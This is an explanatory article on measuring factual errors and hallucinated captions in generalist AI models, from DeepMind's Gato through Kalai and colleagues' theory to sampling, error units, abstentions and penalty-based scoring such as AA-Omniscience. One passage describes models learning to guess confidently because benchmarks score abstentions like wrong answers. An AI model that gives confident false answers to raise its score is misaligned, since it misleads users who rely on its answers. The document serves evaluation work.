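# Factual errors and hallucinated captions in generalist AI models: measuring reliability across many uses

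## What a generalist model's wrong answers and captions look like

A generalist model is a single neural network, with one set of weights, that people use for many kinds of task. The same network may hold a conversation, caption a photograph and steer a robot arm. Its errors can differ by task. In conversation it may name the wrong capital city, and when captioning a photograph it may describe an action that the photograph does not show. Anyone deciding how far to trust such a model needs to know how often each kind of error happens, and a demonstration of the model's abilities does little to show this.

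Gato, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in May 2022, is a convenient early example because its makers printed some of its errors. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato as a 1.2-billion-parameter transformer, the network design behind most language models, trained on 604 tasks. Gato used the same weights to chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The team kept the network small so that it could run fast enough to control the robot in real time.

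One network could do all this because the team turned every kind of data into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. Text became pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, images became squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and button presses became integers. Continuous quantities, such as the torque on a robot's joint, went into one of 1,024 bins. The network then learned to predict the next token from the ones before it. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, counted only text and actions, so images served only as context. When Gato trained on a photograph with its caption, it was therefore penalized for giving low probability to the caption's words, but there was no separate penalty for mentioning things that the photograph did not contain.

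### The errors in the Gato paper

The paper's first figure shows Gato answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. In a later sample dialogue, it reportedly answers Marseille. AI Business' *DeepMind's Gato* reports that the system gave each answer on different occasions, and Malay Mail (2022), citing TechCrunch, also reported the Marseille answer.

Gato produced three captions for one photograph that the team had kept out of training. The first was "Man biting a kite while standing on a construction site". The second described a large truck "in the middle of a road", and the third a truck parked near some rocks, with a kite painted on its back. The main subject is a man in the first caption and a truck in the other two. The man is biting the kite in the first, but it is painted on the truck in the third. The setting changes from a construction site to a road to some rocks. Even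 a reader who has never seen the photograph can tell that at least one caption is wrong, though not which.

Captions for other photographs also disagree. For a baseball scene, one caption describes a player pitching, another describes a man throwing the ball at a pitcher, and a third describes a player at bat with a catcher in the dirt. All three captions for a different picture describe children or boys eating pizza. Their agreement is some evidence that they are correct, but three samples from one network can share a mistake.

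The paper measured these uses very unevenly.

| Kind of work | What the team ran | What it chose to show | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated control, such as games | 50 runs per task | All the simulated tasks used in training | A score per task, from 0% (random play) to 100% (expert) |
| Stacking blocks with a real robot | 200 attempts for each of five sets of shapes | All five sets | Success rates from 24.5% to 76.5%, 50.2% on average |
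| Captions | Three captions per image | The first three samples for the first several held-out images | The captions themselves |
| Dialogue | No stated number of conversations | Hand-picked exchanges | The exchanges, with a remark about their quality |

In the robot tests, Gato failed on 49.8% of its attempts, about the same as an earlier system built for that one task, which failed on 51%. The simulated control scores are harder to interpret. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, meaning it got more than halfway from random play to the expert's level. Malay Mail wrongly inferred from this that Gato beats an expert in more than half of cases. In fact, on the Atari games, Reed and colleagues say that the specialist agents that supplied the training data still outperformed Gato.

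The Gato paper reports no error rate for captions or dialogue. The captions give readers some idea of typical output because the team did not pick out good ones, whereas it hand-picked the dialogues. The closest the paper comes to measuring dialogue errors is a remark below the examples that Gato's replies are "often superficial or factually incorrect", which is too vague to compare with similar remarks about other models.

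### Basic terms

The Marseille answer and the bitten-kite caption are both errors, but checking them requires different information. A *use* is one kind of work that people give a model, with its own inputs, outputs and standard of correctness. The *reference* is whatever an output has to agree with: facts about the world for a question about capitals, the photograph for a caption, the recorded block positions for a robot, or the source document for a summary.

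A *factual error* is a statement that contradicts the facts. A *hallucination* is content presented as true that its reference contradicts or does not support. "Marseille" is both. A caption that says a man is biting a kite is a hallucination if the picture doesn't show that, even though it may well have happened elsewhere.

Outputs can also be partly wrong. A *claim* is the smallest part of an output that can be true or false by itself. The caption about the painted truck contains several claims: there is a truck, it has a kite painted on the back, and it stands by rocks. A *grader*, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides which claims are true. The *error rate* is the number of wrong outputs divided by all outputs of a stated kind. The rate depends on whether the denominator includes *abstentions*, outputs in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not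 know.

Even spotting an abstention can take judgment. In the paper's first figure, someone asks Gato for a poem, and the reply begins "I don't know exactly what to write". This could be read as an honest admission or, equally, as a likely-sounding thing to say in a chat.

The most important distinction here is between capability and reliability. Capability is whether a model can do something, and one good example is strong evidence of it. Gato could name the capital of France. Reliability is how often and how predictably the model fails, and measuring it requires a count of all attempts, including failures. A figure could show two models both answering "Paris" even if one gets the answer wrong once in ten thousand attempts and the other once in three.

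It is easy to overlook whether a model's errors are predictable. Gato's robot results averaged about 50%, but its success rate ranged from roughly a quarter on one set of shapes to roughly three quarters on another, so someone who knows which blocks are on the table can predict its success much better than someone who knows only the average. Answers that change between runs of the same question are harder to plan around (methods for testing this variation come later). According to Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Gato worked well on all the tasks DeepMind reported, though rarely as well as other systems of the time, and this sort of unreliability usually ends up in the fine print.

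### Why fluent output can be wrong

A language model learns to give high probability to text that resembles its training text. A false sentence can be as fluent as a true one, so fluency alone is very weak evidence of accuracy.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a theorem by comparing two jobs. One is producing valid statements. The other is judging them: the model gets a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, and has to tell which is which. Any model that generates text can also act as a judge, if one counts as "valid" everything to which it assigns more than a certain probability. A model that judges badly must then also generate badly:

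err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and err_iiv is the share of statements that it misjudges (the subscript stands for "Is-It-Valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the chosen threshold. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

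As an example of the inequality, suppose the training text never mentions certain people's birthdays. No pattern connects a name with a date, so judging whether a given date is right is little better than chance, and err_iiv is close to one half. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V| / |E| is tiny. The standard training objective also pushes δ towards zero. The inequality therefore gives an error rate near 100% on those birthdays. The proof assumes the training text has no mistakes, so one should expect worse with real text, which does.

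Kalai and colleagues also estimate the error rate for such arbitrary facts from how often each fact appears in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a base model, which has completed only the first stage of training, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen once in a sample is a decent estimate of the probability of encountering something not yet seen.

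Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version of this theory in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version counts anything in the distribution of training documents as a fact, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. Evaluators could not use that definition, because it would count a true birthday missing from Wikipedia as a hallucination. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by starting with statements already divided into valid ones and errors.

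Gato's answer of Marseille for the capital of France does not look like the same kind of error as a wrong birthday. Web pages and books name the capital constantly, and Kalai and colleagues observe that large language models seldom err on facts that come up so often. They use another category, "poor models", for errors that occur when there is a pattern to learn but the network fails to capture it. Their example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, while a reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and correctly answered one. Gato's error plausibly belongs in this category, because the network was small and about 85% of its training mixture was control data, while the large text collection made up only 6.7%. This is a guess based on Gato's size and training data, and a handful of dialogues can't confirm it.

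Captions can also go wrong because a network learns which words go together as well as which words go with which pixels, so a caption can describe what usually accompanies an object instead of what is visible. Trucks are usually on roads, so "in the middle of a road" is a likely continuation for a truck wherever it is. Kalai and colleagues include this kind of error, known generally as spurious correlation, among the causes of hallucination they collect from earlier work, but they do not test it on captions. It explains some of Gato's errors better than others. People rarely bite kites, for example, so word associations do not explain the kite-biting caption very well. Random sampling may have contributed, because the team used a setting that lets less likely words through, and each word then constrains the next. Once a caption has opened with "Man", the rest has to describe the man doing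 something.

All of this concerns the first stage of training. Developers then refine a model in a second stage, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors survive this stage because of how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, and a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. For example, if two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and one abstains on the remaining 30, it scores 70. If the other guesses on those 30 and gets 6 right by luck, it scores 76 and ranks higher, despite giving 24 false answers.

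They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way, with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, but even there an "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They propose adding a stated penalty for wrong answers to the main benchmarks (the section on scoring factual answers covers such rules), because one more specialised hallucination test would do little to offset the many tests that reward guessing.

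Guessing certainly raises a model's expected score under all-or-nothing grading, and the paper itself calls the proof trivial. Its survey of benchmarks is small but easy to check. The evidence that these benchmarks make models hallucinate is weaker. Developers plausibly tune their models to do well on famous tests, but the paper argues for this from incentives and does not measure how much hallucination it causes. Its chart of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, shows that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This is consistent with the argument, but other features of that training could have had the same effect. The argument also cannot explain Gato's errors, because Gato learned only by imitating recorded text and actions, with no later training stage that rewarded lucky guesses.

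Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models. This is their answer to the main objection, which is that hallucination is inevitable and better grading could never eliminate it. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which never hallucinates because it says "I don't know" to everything else. By their inequality, such a program must have a large δ, meaning that it is badly calibrated as a model of language. The objection also has theoretical support. Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) and Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a trade-off in which, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or miss part of the range of valid ones.

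This argument is logically sound, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants a generalist model, because such a model is useful for attempting tasks outside a fixed list. Better grading could stop a model from inventing a birthday, but the model still wouldn't know the date. A model that abstains more makes fewer errors but also answers fewer questions, and how many unanswered questions are acceptable depends on the use.

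### The 2022 dispute over scale

Reed and colleagues thought that Gato's factual mistakes in dialogue "could likely be improved with further scaling". They trained three versions, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger ones had higher average scores on control tasks after the same amount of training data. That comparison didn't include facts or captions, so the prediction for those relied on results from larger language models elsewhere.

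Nando de Freitas, one of the paper's senior researchers, went much further in public, saying "it's all about scale now". The Next Web pointed out that DeepMind itself had not claimed Gato was capable of general intelligence. De Freitas's list of remaining work included safety, memory, efficiency and new kinds of data as well as bigger models.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, took the same errors as a sign that something was deeply wrong with the approach. He saw in Gato "moments of brilliance coupled with absolute discomprehension", and argued that critics of neural networks had described the same kind of failure in 1988. He answered the objection that people make mistakes too by saying that if one of his children routinely made errors like these, he would take the child to a neurologist. He wanted researchers to borrow more from the study of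 human thinking, including the explicit handling of symbols. He also quotes Murray Shanahan of DeepMind, Gato's developer, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation.

That answer depends largely on the word "routinely". The kind of error a system makes can be revealing, and Marcus is right that a person looking at a truck would not make an error like the bitten kite. But the paper gave no figures on how often Gato made such errors, so neither he nor de Freitas could have used it to settle whether they were routine.

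Marcus's critics complained that each failure he pointed out tended to disappear in the next, bigger model. In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus conceded that this was "not altogether" inaccurate. He did not change his conclusion, though, and Marcus (2025) still described scaling as a premise he had long thought unlikely to succeed.

Later models supported the Gato team's view on commonly repeated facts, which large language models seldom get wrong, according to Kalai and colleagues in 2025. But they also supported Marcus's point about unreliability. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, DeepSeek-V3, a model about five hundred times Gato's size, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

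## Choosing the uses to test and defining an error in each

An evaluator should decide what a test is for before choosing any questions or pictures. A company about to release an assistant needs to know how often it will mislead its users, whereas a researcher comparing two models may only need to know which does better on the same questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to start by writing down their purpose, then define exactly what they are measuring and measure its components separately. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union.

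A test of a generalist model is naturally divided by use, but there is no standard list of uses to copy. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a four-stage method for building a test from several events that suit an organisation's own objectives. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the draft does not prescribe tests that every system must pass, because AI systems and their risks vary too much. This flexibility is sensible, but it also lets a developer leave out uses that its model handles badly. Fixing the list in writing before anyone sees results makes that harder, and the International Network considers such preregistration best practice.

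The example from here on is an invented assistant, a single generalist model with five uses. People ask it short factual questions, have it answer questions from documents they supply, and have it caption their images. They also have it use tools for tasks, such as moving a meeting in a calendar, and ask it about medication.

### Listing the uses

Once people are using a model, its request logs are the best source for the list of uses to test. The evaluator reads a random sample of requests and sorts them into uses, which also gives each use's share of requests. An evaluator who guesses the uses instead can get them badly wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 responses from people's conversations with language models, and only 12 contained factual claims. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals, so a test of trivia questions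 would have missed most of what these people wanted.

Before release there are no logs, so the evaluator has to work from the model's intended purpose and from evidence about what people ask elsewhere. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that people seek much the same knowledge from each other on Reddit as from AI systems, which gives some support for using public forums. That evidence covers only one subject and one forum, so the evaluator should replace forum data with real logs as soon as they exist.

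Some uses need splitting because their parts differ in difficulty or harm. Gato's average for stacking blocks, for example, hid large differences between sets of shapes. Many of the assistant's medication questions look like its short factual questions, but a wrong dose can injure someone. Medication questions also make up only 5% of requests, so their errors would barely change the rate for a larger group. The evaluator therefore gives them their own row and counts them nowhere else. Every split requires more test items, so parts are worth separating only if someone would act differently on the results.

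Next to each use's share, the evaluator records how much harm an error would do and whether the user would probably notice it. User satisfaction is a poor guide to either. Two of the mistakes reported in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* concerned health, including an underestimate of deaths from pregnancy in the US. In two cases, a user preferred the response with the most mistakes.

### Drawing the test items

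Within each use, the evaluator draws requests at random, so that the error rate on the sample estimates the error rate on that use. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. It is uncommon in AI testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, while 12.3% relied entirely on easily obtained data. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

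Convenient items can mislead even when each is a good question. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

Uses that are rare but where errors can do serious harm need their own quota. A sample of 200 requests from all of the assistant's traffic would include only about 10 medication questions, and another sample might include half as many. The evaluator instead decides in advance how many medication questions to test and samples them from medication requests alone. If the logs contain too few, a pharmacist can write more, but the evaluator should report results on those separately because they are not a sample of what people ask.

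The same caution applies to items chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, a safety report that accompanies a model, describes a set of tests for disallowed content as conversations "representative of production data". OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* system card adds that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses and tracking progress on them, but users can't infer from it how often to expect an error.

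The evaluator also needs to set aside some items for adjusting prompts and settings, and keep them out of the reported results. The International Network calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. It suggests looking closely at two to five items first, then using 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, and refers readers to the UK AI Security Institute for details. These percentages are a starting point, since someone testing a finished assistant in exactly the form its users will get has little to tune and can keep far more items for the final test.

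### What the evaluator counts as an error

For each use, the evaluator chooses a reference, the unit to count and a rule for calling an output wrong. The table gives one reasonable set of choices for the assistant.

| Use | Reference | Unit | Wrong if | Likely cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | Facts of the world | Response | It gives a false answer to the question | Usually low |
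| Answers from supplied documents | The document | Response | The document contradicts or does not support at least one claim | Moderate, and hard to notice without rereading |
| Image captions | The image | Caption | The image contradicts or does not support at least one claim | Low for most people, higher for a blind user |
| Tool tasks | Recorded state of the system | Episode (one attempt, from request to final state) | The final state is not what the user requested | Moderate to high if the action is hard to undo |
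| Medication questions | Facts of the world, as given in official drug information | Response | It contains at least one false medical claim | High |

Evaluators need to carefully choose the reference they check answers against. Some of the errors in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* were "zombie statistics", false figures that even sources like Encyclopaedia Britannica sometimes repeat, so a grader who checked against the wrong encyclopaedia would have marked them correct. Other errors were numbers that were slightly off, so evaluators need to decide in advance how large a discrepancy to accept. In two further cases, the model said it could help with a language-learning task and then failed. The paper counts these separately from factual errors, and evaluators need a rule for them too.

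The choice of unit can greatly change the error rate. If 100 answers contain 1,000 claims, and 40 false claims are spread across 25 of the answers, the error rate is 4% by claim and 25% by answer. The rate by claim suits someone who will check or use claims one at a time, while the rate by answer matters more to someone who will act on a whole answer.

It is impossible to work out the answer rate from the claim rate alone. With ten claims in every answer, the 40 false claims could fill four answers completely or appear singly in 40 answers, so a claim rate of 4% is compatible with any answer rate from 4% to 40%. If each claim were false independently with probability p, the share of answers with at least one false claim among n would be:

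1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.04 and n = 10, this comes to about 33.5%. The example has a lower error rate per answer because its false claims cluster, averaging 1.6 in each answer that has any.

Whether errors are counted per claim or per response can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing four models, shows a slightly lower rate of incorrect claims for o3 than for GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%). But 22.0% of o3's responses had at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. o3's responses also had more correct claims on average (7.7 against 6.8), so the reversal may be because its answers are longer and have more room for mistakes. The differences are small, and the two measures also differ in which errors they count, since the second includes only major ones.

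Counting claims also gives a trivial detail the same weight as the point of the question. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compared normal responses with ones that had wrong key information. FActScore, a popular measure that weights all claims equally, was only about 5–7% lower for the altered responses. Checking whether any vital claim was wrong worked far better, catching 75% of the altered responses to open-ended questions and almost 90% for questions with a single answer. For medication questions, the evaluator should therefore count responses rather than claims, or at least report vital claims separately. Graders can also mark wrong *spans* of words, which helps a developer find errors, but a rate by word would give a rambling false sentence more weight than one wrong digit in a dose.

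The threshold for calling something an error matters at least as much as the unit. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI systems that write up medical consultations. The share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. The paper also describes a vendor that published a 90.2% rate for capturing information but counted an omission as a defect only if it was major or critical. Nobody could have known this from the rate alone. Evaluators should therefore publish the rule with the rate, along with a few borderline outputs and how the graders judged them.

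### Right, wrong, abstained or unusable

Each output is then right, wrong, an abstention or unusable. An unusable output is one that nobody can score, perhaps because it broke off halfway or came in a format that the grading program couldn't read. The evaluator reports all four counts, which should add up to the number of test items.

Abstentions should be counted separately because they can make two models' error rates hard to compare. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report that one OpenAI model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained 52% of the time and another, o4-mini, only 1%. Calculating the error rate over all questions instead of only attempted ones therefore more than halves the first model's rate but barely changes the second's. Kalai and colleagues define an abstention as giving no specific answer, so "I'm not sure, but probably Marseille" counts as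 a wrong attempt at a question about the capital of France.

An error rate needs a stated denominator even when the model never abstains. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 9 of the 12 responses with factual claims had at least one error. That is 75% of the responses that could have contained an error, but 18% of all 50 responses.

Counting unusable outputs as wrong turns a formatting problem into a factual error, and dropping them can make a model look more dependable than it is. This could affect many published scores. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require at least some answers in a structured format such as JSON, which can itself be difficult for models. They recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries. Retries are fair when the aim is to measure what the model knows, but in a tool task, a missing bracket can make a calendar update fail and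 leave the user with the wrong meeting time, so the evaluator should report first attempts too. The International Network also advises reading transcripts to find formatting errors and subtle refusals, which an average score doesn't show.

### The assistant's results

The evaluator draws the test items, runs the assistant once on each and has people judge the outputs.

| Use | Share of requests | Test items | Wrong, as judged by people |
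|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 40% | 500 | 30 |
| Answers from supplied documents | 30% | 400 | 12 |
| Image captions | 15% | 300 | 45 |
| Tool tasks | 10% | 100 | 20 |
| Medication questions | 5% | 60 | 0 |

Each row counts whole outputs, and its denominator is every test item, including any abstentions or unusable outputs. The error rates are 6% for short factual questions, 3% for answers from documents, 15% for captions and 20% for tool tasks. Averaging them requires choosing weights, so the rows stay separate for now.

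Finding no errors in the 60 medication items doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. The section on sample sizes shows how high it could be. The quota guarantees that this use appears in the test, but 60 items are few for a use in which an error could injure someone, and slightly fewer than sampling in proportion to traffic would have given.

### What public benchmarks miss

Using a public benchmark saves much of this work because it comes with questions and answers, but benchmarks often have problems with *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observes that claims about AI capabilities often don't match what the benchmark behind them measured. The results also need *external validity*, meaning that they carry over to other settings. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) illustrates this with the question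 of whether a model that excels at International Mathematical Olympiad problems will also solve textbook linear algebra problems accurately.

Benchmark items can look very different from real requests. *RealSWE* (2026) compared 718 requests that people made to coding assistants with 1,229 problems from two well-known programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. About 88% of the real requests gave too little information, such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it", compared with only 7% of the benchmark problems, which often included details such as steps for reproducing a bug. The paper infers that benchmarks probably overestimate how well models code for real users. This is plausible, but comparing the wording of requests can't show by how much. There seems to be a similar mismatch outside programming. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* found that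 climate benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while people want broader explanations that they can apply.

Benchmarks also leave many uses out. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) identified six capabilities people commonly rely on and found that current benchmark metrics didn't capture two of them at all, namely reviewing work and structuring data. Bean and colleagues found that under 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

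*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close variants of them, so its score may partly reflect memory. Bean and colleagues cite GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, on which models did significantly worse when researchers gave them new problems of a similar kind. They consider contamination the likely cause. They also note that a benchmark can lose its value even if nobody leaks the answers, because developers keep the methods that improve scores on it. A model with internet access may look up the answers.

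Secret test items help with this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that keeps models from seeing its test data in advance and will initially focus on models that handle both images and text. But a secret question can still be unlike anything that users ask. Private request logs are better for both secrecy and realism, provided that the developer doesn't train on them. A developer that trains on user conversations must remove the test requests first.

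Borrowing a benchmark still makes sense for comparing models with each other or with published results. It also helps check a test's set-up, because a score far below the developer's own may mean that the evaluator is running a degraded copy of the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. A small team might use one to screen out weak models before paying people to judge answers to real requests.

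Before borrowing an existing test set, the evaluator should read a sample of its items and check that they resemble the use, that they are neither too easy nor too hard to show differences between the models, and that the answers have not been public for years. For the assistant, a public set of short factual questions would be the easiest to justify. Its results should still be reported beside the table rather than in the first row, because the 500 items in that row are a random sample of what the assistant's users ask.

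## Scoring factual answers in text

The assistant writes text that can state something false in three of its uses: answering short factual questions, answering from supplied documents and answering medication questions. How a grader scores the text depends on its length and on the reference. A short answer is right or wrong as a whole, while an answer from a document has to agree with that document. The grader usually has to check the claims in a long answer one at a time.

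### Short answers

The simplest method is to ask the model a question with one right answer and compare its reply with that answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 such questions. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the question is who was US president in 1995, "Bill Clinton" is correct, "George Bush" is incorrect, and "I'd have to look that up" is not attempted.

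Some replies don't clearly fit one grade, so the evaluator needs a rule for them in advance. If the right answer is Clinton, the reply "Either Clinton or Bush" contains it, but if such replies counted as correct, a model could pass any test by listing every candidate. A sensible rule is to mark a reply correct only if it commits to Clinton.

The questions also need answers that stay correct over time. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only questions whose answers never change or that specify a date.

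GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on SimpleQA when it came out, but the test is now too easy for a model that can search the web. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search, and about 3% of the test's items are probably faulty, so there is almost no room left for improvement. SimpleQA is still useful for testing what a model knows without looking anything up. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up version for that purpose, with 1,000 questions filtered and modified from the original. It is meant to fix wrong reference answers and a skewed selection of questions, and it has better instructions for the automatic grader.

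Short answers are much easier to score, but *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* leaves open whether a model that improves on short answers also improves on long ones.

### What to do with "I don't know"

Suppose models X and Y are given the same 100 short questions. X gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Y gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 35.

| Measure | X | Y |
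|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions (accuracy) | 70% | 60% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 30% | 5% |
| Wrong, out of attempted questions | 30% | 7.7% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 12.5% |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 1 | 40 | 55 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 3 | −20 | 45 |

X has the highest accuracy but does worse on every other measure. The three error rates use the same wrong answers but suit different decisions. The rate over all questions estimates how often someone who asks a question will get a false answer. The rate over attempted questions is for someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have. The last rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it can't give the right one, and it is the easiest to misread. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one has a rate of 100%, while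 a model with 10 right, 40 wrong and 50 abstentions has a rate of only 44%.

The last two rows of the table take points off for wrong answers. The size of the penalty can come from how confident the evaluator wants the model to be before it answers. Say that a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model thinks its answer has probability p of being right, it can expect to earn

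p − (1 − p)k

by giving it. Abstaining earns zero, so answering is worthwhile only if this is positive, which means that

p > k / (1 + k)

An evaluator who wants answers only when the model's confidence exceeds some threshold t should make this cut-off equal to t. Solving t = k / (1 + k) for k gives

k = t / (1 − t)

A penalty of one point therefore suits a threshold of 50%, three points suits 75%, and nine points suits 90%. For the assistant's medication questions, the evaluator might reasonably want a threshold of 99%, where one wrong answer cancels 99 right ones.

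For this to work, the prompt has to state the penalty, because the penalty determines how confident a model should be before it answers. The model's confidence also has to match its accuracy (calibration, which a later section tests). An evaluator can rescore old answers with a new penalty, as the table does, but that doesn't show how the models would have responded if the prompt had stated that penalty, and X might have abstained more.

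### AA-Omniscience

The best-known test that penalises wrong answers is *AA-Omniscience*, which Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, released in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health, law and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The model gets no documents or tools. The prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

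Another model grades each reply. One of the four grades, "partly correct", is for answers that are accurate but not precise enough. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

The main score, the Omniscience Index, takes incorrect answers from correct ones:

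100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses one point, which makes answering worthwhile whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. According to Jackson and colleagues, the prompt asks for confidence without giving a number, so a cautious model that answers only when it is 90% sure will miss points it could have won.

The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which has the narrowest denominator in the table above:

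incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

This rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, but it is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, and the newsletter writer karozieminski explained that this didn't mean it was wrong 86% of the time. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43%, or about 37% of all questions.

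A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, and its full answers were wrong more often than right. Jackson and colleagues describe it as more reliable than models of similar accuracy. That comparison may be fair, but readers still had good reason to doubt its answers.

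Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero on the index. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8 points, although its accuracy was lower, at 36%. By early 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the top model, with a score of 33.

The current version of AA-Omniscience dates from October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the company removed questions that had become too easy. Most models therefore score lower on this version, and its scores aren't comparable with older ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Scores on the public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average across 86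 models, which is good evidence that models haven't gained much from seeing the public ones.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 are a real pair much like Y and X. Some of the figures below come from Artificial Analysis, and others come from working backwards through the formulas. Those marked "about" depend on rounded scores.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | about 59% | 68% |
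| Wrong, out of all questions | about 5% | about 22% |
| Abstained or partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Index | 54 | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the list, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to compare because the published figures mix two settings. At its maximum setting, it can't have been wrong on more than about 18% of all questions, or its accuracy would have put it among the top three.

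### Are the penalties fair?

One complaint about penalties for wrong answers is that their size is arbitrary. Jackson and colleagues set the penalty in AA-Omniscience at one point, equal to the reward for a right answer, following a scheme from the SimpleQA paper that left the number open. Nothing about the benchmark requires the two to be equal, and a different penalty can change the models' ranking.

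This is true, but plain accuracy also involves a choice of penalty. It sets the penalty at zero, which is right only if a false answer does no more harm than no answer, and that is hard to believe of most uses. The evaluator can also calculate how much the choice matters. X and Y tie when 70 − 30k = 60 − 5k, or k = 0.4, so Y scores higher at any penalty above 0.4 points. That corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 29%. Anyone who would rather hear "I don't know" than an answer with a one in three chance of being right should therefore prefer Y, whatever exact penalty they would choose. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 tie at a penalty of about half a point. Publishing the tie point along with the scores would address most of this objection.

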